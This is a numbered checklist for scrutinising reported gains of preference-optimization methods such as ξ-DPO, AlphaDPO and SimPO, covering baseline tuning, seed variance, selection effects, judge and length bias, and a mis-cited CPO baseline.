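1. Convert relative gains into percentage points. If AlphaDPO won 30% of comparisons, a 12% relative improvement would be 3.6 points.
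2. Write out the gradient weights, then look for changes to the other two steps. One of ξ-DPO's settings directly controls how many samples it filters out, so some of the gain could come from selection. Training SimPO on the same filtered pairs would separate the two effects.
3. Look at how well the baselines were tuned. The repeated tuning of SimPO is a point in ξ-DPO's favour. AlphaDPO began from SimPO's settings and is sensitive to them, so it needs a search of its own, and so does plain DPO.
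4. Ask whether the new method uses information that the baseline ignores, such as scores in place of labels. If it does, compare it with another method that uses the same information.
5. Find the spread across training seeds. A standard error from the benchmark's questions covers only the uncertainty of testing one finished model, and a spread of exactly zero suggests that the seed had no effect.
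6. Count the comparisons, including the settings that the experimenters tried and dropped. If they chose the best setting on the benchmark they report, look for a second benchmark that played no part in the choice.
7. Check response length, answer format and the judge. A gain that disappears under length adjustment, lenient grading or a second judge is not a general gain in quality.
8. See whether the result holds for other model families, sizes and numbers of epochs. For ξ-DPO, the Llama exception matters more to someone training Llama than the average does.
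9. Make sure that the baselines are the methods their names suggest. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing reviews. But its citation for CPO leads to a 2017 paper on constrained policy optimization, a different algorithm with the same initials, so only the code can settle which loss it tested.
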